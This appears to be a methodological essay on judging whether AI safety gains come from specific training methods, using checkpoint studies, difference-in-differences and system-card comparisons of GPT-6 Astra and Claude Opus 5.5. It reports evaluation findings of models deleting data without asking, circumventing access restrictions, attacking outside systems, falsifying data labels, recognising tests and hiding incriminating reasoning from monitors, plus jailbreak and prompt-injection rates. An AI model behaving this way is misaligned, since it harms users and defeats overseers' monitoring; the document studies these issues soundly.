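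Gundlach and colleagues looked for the same gain in ablations, changing one component of a small modern model at a time and measuring how much computation it needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Together, the components they tested made training less than 10 times more efficient. When they included published estimates for improvements they had not tested, the total was still below 100 times.

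Their main explanation is that some improvements help more at larger scale. They write the gain as a function f(C), where the new algorithm needs only C/f(C) operations to match the old one's performance with C. For many improvements f is roughly constant, but it grew with C when they compared the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, which processes text one token at a time. The Transformer was about 8 times more efficient at an easy performance target and 29 times at a harder one.

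| Source of the gain at 2023 scale | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early Transformers | 352 times |
| Balancing model size and training data better | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6 times |
| All three multiplied together | About 3,360 times |

Their total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues estimated. Better data could explain some of the gap. The earlier estimate may also be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill (2025) that correcting for the correlation between compute and measured efficiency could reduce it about tenfold.

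Interactions between components widen the gap between the experiment and the comparison across released models. Multiplying the separate ablation results predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the components together gave only a 7.9-fold gain, so relying on the separate results would have understated the disagreement.

The answer also depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with increasing amounts of compute. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of ordinary Transformers. Developers' compute budgets have grown about fourfold each year, so a single invention whose value rises with scale can look like steady progress in algorithms.

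The 352-fold figure is an extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters to training runs of the size developers used in 2023, so a small error in the slope would change it a great deal. The experiments are better evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale than of how large it has become.

This makes Yuan and colleagues' explanation more plausible, since a controlled pair on a smaller model could understate what a method does for a larger one. It does not show that the gain from safe completions grows with model size. OpenAI could test this by training controlled pairs at several sizes.

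### Before-and-after differences across families

When nobody can retrain the models, a researcher can compare changes within model families instead. Suppose several developers adopt a safety method between two releases, and their models' average safety score rises from 60 to 75. Over the same period, the average for developers that don't adopt it rises from 65 to 72. The estimated effect is

(75 − 60) − (72 − 65) = 8 points

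Economists call this difference-in-differences. Like fixed effects, it removes constant differences between families, and it also removes any improvement they all share. Its key assumption is parallel trends: without the method, the adopters' average score would have changed by the same amount as the other developers'. In symbols, with S(0) for the score a model would have without the method,

average change in S(0) among adopters = average change in S(0) among the others

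Nobody can observe the left side after adoption. In the example, the assumption says that the adopters would have reached 67 without the method.

The assumption is likely to fail if developers adopt a method because their last model did badly. Suppose the adopters' models normally score 66, but an unlucky release scored 60. Even without the method, their next release would have regained those 6 points and gained the shared improvement of 7, reaching 73. The method's true effect is then 2 points, not 8.

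LaLonde found the same problem in the job-training data. Women in the programme had earned an average of $854 two years before it and $393 the year before. Comparing the growth in their earnings with growth in the survey groups gave estimates between $2,126 and $3,578, whereas the experiment gave $851. Smith (2000) cites later evidence that the assumptions behind difference-in-differences fit job-training programmes very poorly.

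Having several releases from before adoption helps show whether the two groups' scores were already moving apart, which would make the parallel-trends assumption hard to defend. An average over several earlier releases is also less sensitive to one bad model. Trends can differ widely between developers. In Parikh's data on one-word answers, later Gemini, Grok and GPT models gave more conventional answers, while several of the newest Claude models gave less conventional ones. Parikh did not measure safety, but *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* also reported opposite trends in attack success.

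The researcher must also decide whether to compare changes in percentage points or in proportion. Suppose attack success falls from 40% to 20% among non-adopters, and the adopters started at 10%. Parallel trends in percentage points would imply a rate of −10% for the adopters without adoption, which is impossible. A proportional trend would imply 5%. When the groups start at very different rates, this choice can affect the estimate more than the choice of method does.

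Families in which both releases share a base model provide cleaner evidence. DeepSeek built V3-0324 and V3.2 from the same pretrained model, yet the average surprisal of their answers in Parikh's test, which measures how unusual the answers are, rose from 1.61 bits for V3-0324 to 3.23 for V3.2. Training after the original base must account for most of that change, although it included both continued training and a new reinforcement learning recipe. The gap narrowed to 0.55 bits when both models were tested with less random sampling, so the later training had mainly made the answers more varied.

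### Scores after each stage of an open recipe

Some developers publish a checkpoint after every stage of training. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) did this in *Tülu 3* for a post-training recipe that the Allen Institute for AI applied to three Llama 3.1 base models. They report average scores on six safety tests, where higher is safer. The last column gives the score of Meta's own assistant built on the same base.

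| Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After direct preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning | Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 75.2 |
| 70 billion | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 76.5 |
| 405 billion | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 86.8 |

All three models were safest after supervised fine-tuning. The later stages improved their overall averages but lowered the safety score, by 7.6 points on the smallest model and 1 point on the largest. About 15% of the prompts available for preference training concerned safety or requests a model should decline, compared with 12% in supervised fine-tuning, so a lack of safety examples in preference training does not explain the drop. The reinforcement learning stage rewarded only correct mathematics and precise instruction following.

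The difference between two consecutive checkpoints measures the effect of a whole training stage on the model it started from. It doesn't show whether the data, the training method or more training was responsible, or what the same stage would do elsewhere in the recipe. Lambert and colleagues released their data and checkpoints, so outsiders can investigate further, for example by repeating preference training from the fine-tuned checkpoint with and without the safety examples.

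Tülu 3 and Meta's models share the same base but differ in their entire post-training recipe. Tülu 3 leads by 10 and 12 points at the two smaller sizes and has no lead at the largest. Lambert and colleagues also did not hold out any safety tests during development, so the scores may overstate how well their recipe works.

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the stages of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter models. The Instruct version answers directly, while the Think version reasons first. The table shows the percentage of final answers that an automatic judge considered unsafe on SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, another set of hazardous requests.

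| Olmo 3 checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 |

Preference training again made both versions less safe. The same institute developed Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, so this result does not independently confirm that preference training generally reduces safety.

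Reading such a table correctly requires knowing which checkpoint each stage started from. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports that the Instruct model was fine-tuned from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint, not from the base, so comparing it with the base measures the combined effect of both datasets. Unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench fell from 39% for the base to 3% for the Instruct model, with the Think data removing 30 points and the Instruct data 6. On AILuminate, the Think data removed about 22 points and the Instruct data about 9.

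Part of the first step may also come from learning to answer at all. Parikh separated this from a change in preferences by measuring the probabilities that base models gave to a short list of possible answers. The base models already ranked the most popular answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, and fine-tuning did not raise that share. A safety researcher could similarly compare the probabilities of a refusal and a harmful reply before and after fine-tuning.

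Latif and colleagues also tested models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the Olmo 3 base. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% for the version trained on instruction following to 55.7% for the General version. A claim that reinforcement learning makes a model safer or less safe is therefore not very informative unless it specifies the training data and the reward.

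The final Think model was less safe than the final Instruct model on both benchmarks, but Latif and colleagues warn against attributing this to reasoning because the models differed in training data and objectives. They also tested Qwen3, which lets users switch reasoning on or off without changing the model's parameters. Switching it on raised the unsafe rate at all four sizes tested, by between 1.7 and 9.1 points, although the smallest increase could be due to chance. The reasoning version was therefore less safe in both comparisons, but the Qwen3 test measures only the effect of reasoning before an answer, not how training a model to reason affects its safety.

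### The designs side by side

The costs below assume that the researcher already has a suitable safety benchmark.

| Design | What it identifies | Key assumption | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-base comparison | The method's effect on one base model under one recipe | The two arms differ only in the method | Training at least two versions from the branch point | The effect is different on another base or at a larger scale |
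| Both methods crossed with several base models | How the method's effect varies between those bases | The arms differ only in the method on every base | Training at least two versions of each base | Too few bases to tell size from their other differences |
| Two successive releases | The combined effect of everything the developer changed | To credit the method, nothing else can have affected safety | Testing two models | The method gets credit for newer data or more safety training |
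| Cross-model regression | The difference in safety between models with and without the method at equal capability | To read it as an effect, the two groups would have scored alike without the method | Testing dozens of models and finding out how developers trained them | Developers combine the method with other changes, or no comparable models lack it |
| Before-and-after differences across families | The method's average effect on the families that adopted it | Adopters and non-adopters would have changed equally without the method | Testing at least two releases from every family | Developers adopt the method after an unusually bad release |
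| Stage-by-stage scores | The effect of adding one whole stage to the previous checkpoint | The published order of checkpoints is correct, and the test suits both | Testing published checkpoints | One ingredient gets credit for the entire stage |

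## Judging a published safety claim

Readers can work out what a published safety comparison supports by taking four steps in order. The steps don't require training the missing version of a model or fitting a regression, which most readers can't do.

1. Copy out the exact claim and the date of the document. "This model is safer" and "this method made it safer" are different claims, and some sentences could mean either.
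2. Find the comparison behind the claim: which two models, on which test, with which filters and instructions switched on.
3. List everything that differs between the two models besides the method, and anything about the test that could favour one of them.
4. Choose the wording. If only the method differs, the claim can read "this method made the model safer". If other things differ too, it should read "this model is safer than that one on this test", provided that the test was fair to both.

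The date matters because developers revise these documents. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and updated it on three later dates that month. One update corrected health scores from a misconfigured test.

### GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter summary published on the same day, says that Astra uses new techniques for robustness training and is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The sentence mentions the training alongside the gain but doesn't quite say that one caused the other. OpenAI is more direct in the system card, where it says it believes Astra's high refusal rates reflect "the effectiveness of our robustness training".

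Astra differs from Sol in much more than its robustness training. OpenAI describes alignment improvements at stages ranging from the composition of pretraining data to grading in reinforcement learning. Astra is also far more capable at finding and exploiting security flaws.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) credits new training techniques and reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. This 32.5-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of the new techniques, because Astra was compared with Sol rather than with a version of Astra that received Sol's robustness training. The techniques probably account for some of the gap, since training a model against jailbreaks is an obvious way to make it resist them.

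Nearly all of the improvements in this table are comparisons with Sol. A lower number is better in every row except the first.

| What OpenAI measured | Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in cyber jailbreak tests | Sol, then Astra | 59% | 91.5% |
| Hidden malicious instructions that succeeded within 15 attempts | Sol, then Astra | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Attempts to get round a warning or access restriction | Sol, then Astra | 64% | 19% |
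| Attacks on forbidden systems planted in a hard hacking test | Sol, then Astra | 55.4% | 0% |
| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 coding tasks | Sol, then Astra | 73 | 34 |
| Harmful outcomes in simulated office work | Sol, then Astra | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Harmful outcomes in simulated office work | Astra without, then with, a confirmation policy | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Some of these tests are fairer to Sol than others. OpenAI created its fixed set of jailbreaks using attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models, and it acknowledges that those models' lower scores are therefore expected. An attack aimed at an older model's weaknesses may fail on Astra because Astra has different weaknesses, as Chang and colleagues found for models with different pretraining. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. This guards against Astra having learned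 to resist only familiar attackers, but it doesn't correct for the prompts having been written to break older models.

Another test largely avoided that problem by using attackers that adjust their strategy to each model's answers over several turns. Astra also improved on earlier models on this test, so the claim that it is more robust doesn't depend on the fixed prompts.

The hidden instructions in the second row came from Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems against attacks. OpenAI says the Astra version in that test had its safeguards enabled. A reader should check whether Sol had equivalent safeguards before attributing the difference between 27.0% and 8.5% to the models themselves.

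### Matched tasks and matched models

The coding comparison is careful, but a reader could easily mistake it for a controlled experiment on training. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation fixed up to the last turn, and had both models, Astra and Sol, produce that turn. A monitor rated each result for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions such as deleting cloud data without asking, and Astra received 34 flags at that level while Sol received 73. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%.

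Astra and Sol did the same tasks, so Astra didn't get fewer flags by having easier work. But OpenAI trained the two models differently, and any of those differences could explain the result. The result supports the claim that Astra misbehaved less than Sol on these tasks, but it doesn't identify the cause.

Even that interpretation assumes that the monitor catches the same share of misbehaviour in both models. OpenAI says it judged misalignment from the models' written reasoning, and reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. This difference could explain the whole gap only if the monitor caught Astra's serious misbehaviour less than half as often as Sol's. That seems unlikely for actions like deleting data, since OpenAI found that many highly destructive actions are incriminating even without the reasoning, but it is harder to rule out for subtler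 misbehaviour.

Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 flags. This is a good check, but it misses any awareness that doesn't appear in the written reasoning.

In the office-work test, OpenAI made a different kind of matched comparison by running each model with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and ask for the user's approval.

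| Model | Harmful outcomes without the policy | Harmful outcomes with the policy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 10.8 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 0.4 points |

Within each row, the model's parameters are the same and only the instructions change, so it is reasonable to say the policy made Sol safer in these tests. For Astra, the reduction is so small that it may be chance, and the rate of data leaks rose from 4.3% to 4.5%. OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, so the model may already do most of what the policy requires.

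The policy also narrows Astra's lead over Sol from 15.4 points to 5. OpenAI says users get the policy by default, so the 5-point lead is the better guide for someone switching from Sol to Astra.

### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model has the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which tests Claude in thousands of simulated scenarios. It also describes the model as "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection" (malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads). Both claims describe the model without attributing these results to a training method, so they don't need a control arm.

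They do need a fair comparison, and the more detailed results are mixed. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 includes the following.

| Measure | Compared with | Result for Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Opus 5 | Similar or better on every test reported |
| Single harmful requests | Opus 5 | Slightly fewer harmless responses, mainly on illegal substances |
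| Longer conversations about biological weapons | Earlier model | Better |
| Longer conversations about surveillance and influence operations | Earlier model | Worse |
| Malicious requests to a coding or computer-use agent | Other models tested | Lowest refusal rate |
| Legitimate and dual-use security tasks | Other models tested | Highest rate of assistance |

Each comparison in this table is with another model. The comparisons don't support a headline that Opus 5.5 is "safer than Opus 5", because which model is safer depends on the kind of harm. The last two rows are probably related, since a model that helps more readily with security work may also refuse fewer malicious requests.

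Anthropic says it has broadened its alignment testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. A reader should therefore compare Opus 5.5's scores only with those that older models got on the same version of the audit. OpenAI similarly warns against comparing scores on its own tests from different system cards.

An outsider repeating the comparison could encounter further differences. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), users can't switch off the model's reasoning, a new classifier screens the actions of coding agents, and Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8. A test of hacking requests through the public service might therefore score Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic ran its own agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production.

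Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 would also allow a matched comparison. Their *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. Comparing their responses to the same requests would measure the effect of the additional safeguards, but not the effect of the model's safety training.

### Showing safety without showing its cause

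A developer that wants to release a model has to show that it is safe enough, which doesn't require a control arm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues mainly about the level of risk, with claims such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low". That claim can be true of the current models regardless of which part of their training was responsible for the low risk. If it is false, a controlled experiment showing that one method helped would not make the models safe to release.

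Comparisons with a predecessor can't establish this kind of safety either. Astra could improve on Sol and still behave badly in some situations. In simulated hacking tests that OpenAI describes in its card, the UK AI Security Institute observed malicious actions by Astra, including attacks on outside software providers. These actions occurred in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't specify whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly. The institute notes that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, but doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

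Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

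Some decisions require knowing what caused a safety gain. A developer deciding whether to reuse a method, or a competitor deciding whether to copy it, needs to know what the method contributed. So does a company that wants to remove another safeguard on the grounds that the new training has made it unnecessary. Some arguments about the level of risk also include a claim about cause. In the same report, Anthropic argues that its training processes are somewhat unlikely to have produced hidden, widespread misalignment. Controlled experiments on those processes could strengthen or weaken that argument.

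### What audits of research papers have found

It is hard to measure how often safety studies lack matched controls, though examples are easy to give. Two recent audits are relevant, but neither counted how many safety papers used matched controls.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers for five signs of good practice. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack study of its central claim. The 95% interval for the share of papers that cite one is 0% to 27.8%, so Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in the field.

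This was a pilot for a study of at least 30 papers, and Navaie did all the coding alone. The interval accounts for the small sample but not for coding errors. The measure also penalizes new papers, because nobody can cite a replication that hasn't happened yet. The five signs did not include having a suitable control arm, so a paper with an excellent controlled experiment could fail on verification, and a verified result could still have an unknown cause. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations in substance, but admitting that a comparison has no control takes much less work than training a control model.

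The other audit, *Beyond Correctness* (Sheem, Lee and colleagues, 2026), looked directly at controls, but in a different field, research on models that make predictions from tables of data. Researchers often test whether such a model benefits from the meaning of the column names by shuffling or removing the names. The audit covered 25 such comparisons in nine studies. Eighteen of the comparisons came with an explicit claim that the extra knowledge improved predictions, but only one of those 18 had a control that clearly isolated the improvement. Eleven failed at least one requirement, and the published descriptions of the other six were too incomplete to tell.

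In the audit, a suitable control had to remove the component in question, preserve all the other information and its format, and leave the model and training procedure unchanged. A fixed-base comparison has to meet much the same standard. The audit's figure of 1 in 18 can't be used as an estimate for safety research, though, because the audit was small and the methods differ.

Its explanation of how a control can mislead does carry over. Let Q be a model's accuracy with the right names, with shuffled names, or with neutral labels that have no meaning. Then

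Q(right) − Q(shuffled) = [Q(right) − Q(neutral)] + [Q(neutral) − Q(shuffled)]

The first bracket measures the benefit of the names, and the second measures the harm from shuffling them. On the Credit-g dataset, the right names beat the shuffled ones by 0.066, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but they scored 0.003 worse than neutral labels. The gap therefore came from the harm done by the shuffled names. Comparing against shuffled names can also hide a benefit. On another dataset, Bank, the right names did worse than the shuffled ones but better than neutral labels.

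The same caution applies to the control that shuffles reward scores in safety training. If the model trained on shuffled scores ends up much less safe than the one trained on real scores, part of the gap may come from the shuffled scores making the control less safe. A control that skips that training, or receives a neutral reward, would help separate this harm from the benefit of the real scores.

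### Why the control is often missing

A matched control for a change in pretraining can cost almost as much as the model itself, and a company with limited processors could use them for its next model instead. Cost is a weaker excuse for omitting the control when the method acts only in post-training.

Developers also tend to release many changes together. For example, OpenAI describes alignment work on Astra at stages from pretraining data to reinforcement learning. Testing every combination of ten changes would take 1,024 versions of the model.

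The remaining reasons are harder to document. Developers have commercial reasons to keep their recipes secret, and an outsider who knows only that a company used "new training techniques" can't build a control for them. The company may have run the comparison internally and decided not to publish it. Leaderboards usually rank models by final score, so a developer gains no places by showing that its method produced 3 points of a 20-point improvement, and it might look worse than a competitor that credits its own method with all 20.

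Release deadlines probably matter too, although developers can find time for work they consider necessary. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks to strengthen and test its protections. A control arm doesn't make a model safer, so delaying a release for one is hard to justify. The developer could run the control arm after release, or train a pair of smaller models. The pair that Yuan and colleagues trained for safe completions shows that a large company can publish a controlled comparison alongside a production one.

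### Holding the model constant or redesigning the benchmark

Ren and colleagues doubted that asking researchers to hold the model constant would work. Researchers can easily ignore such a norm, especially if they benefit from a larger apparent gain. Ren and colleagues preferred to build the protection into the benchmark by choosing measures that don't correlate with capability, so that a developer couldn't raise its safety score just by training a stronger model.

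This proposal has the practical advantage that it works on released models, needs no access to anyone's recipe, and puts the burden on a few benchmark designers instead of on every developer. The incentives described above also give some reason to share the doubt about norms. Navaie likewise treats adopting stricter standards as a coordination problem in which early adopters are at a disadvantage, and proposes a scoring rubric that publication venues, funders and laboratories could apply. A conference that required a matched control for any causal claim would make the norm harder to ignore.

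A safety benchmark whose scores don't correlate with capability still can't identify the cause of a gain. Suppose a new model scores 12 points higher than the last one on such a benchmark, and its developer has added a safety method, filtered the training data and switched to a more cautious teacher model. Greater capability is a poor explanation for the gain. But the score can't show how much each of the three changes contributed, because all of them could raise safety without raising capability.

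A lack of correlation with capability among past models also may not hold for future ones. And if greater capability makes models safer in some respect, for example by helping them recognise a disguised request, a benchmark that excludes this effect will understate how much safer the newer model is, which matters to someone deciding whether to use it.

The two proposals therefore address different mistakes. One is presenting general progress as safety progress, and the other is crediting one method with the effect of several changes. A developer that trains a matched pair of models can use almost any valid safety benchmark, even one that correlates with capability.

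### Results before and after mitigations

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the research organisation FAR.AI, recommends that companies test a model's dangerous capabilities before adding safety measures, test afterwards whether the measures work, and publish both sets of results. It also recommends giving government institutes access to the model as it was before the safety measures were added. It found that most companies at the time published only one set of results. OpenAI had published both for its o1 model, while Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the finished system.

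The main argument is that the risk depends on why a model looks safe. One model may lack dangerous knowledge, so its apparent safety doesn't show whether its safeguards would hold for a more capable successor. Another may have dangerous knowledge behind strong safeguards, and the harm could be severe if somebody steals the parameters or gets past the safeguards.

A small case study illustrates this with models that are now old. The researchers had no access to versions from before the safety measures, so they used chemistry questions harmless enough to avoid refusals, then rewrote them as dangerous requests.

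| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o had about as much knowledge as o1 but complied far more often. Measuring only knowledge or only compliance would not have shown both results.

Subtracting one column from the other wouldn't give the effect of the safety measures, though, because one measures a model's knowledge and the other its compliance with requests. To estimate that effect, a company would have to give the same dangerous requests to the same model before and after adding the measures. The difference in compliance would be the combined effect of everything added in between.

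That would be much better than comparing two releases, and it wouldn't require a second pretraining run. But it wouldn't measure the effect of any filtering of the pretraining data, because both versions would share that filtering. The finished model also has to have been trained from the earlier version. Anthropic tested a "helpful-only variant with reduced safety training" of Opus 5.5 to see how well the model could run an influence campaign. If a company trains such a variant separately, it may differ from the finished model in more than its safety measures.

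Publishing both results for successive models would also show where an improvement came from. Here is an invented example, with the share of dangerous requests that each version answers:

| Model | Before safety measures | After safety measures | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older release | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Newer release | 45% | 20% | 25 points |

The finished models differ by 20 points. They already differed by 15 before the company added any safety measures, perhaps because of new pretraining data, and the other 5 come from a larger reduction in the newer model afterwards. If the company credited its new safety training with all 20 points, a reader could see from this table that the claim was too strong. To find out whether the new training caused even the 5-point difference, the company would have to apply the old safety measures to the newer model.
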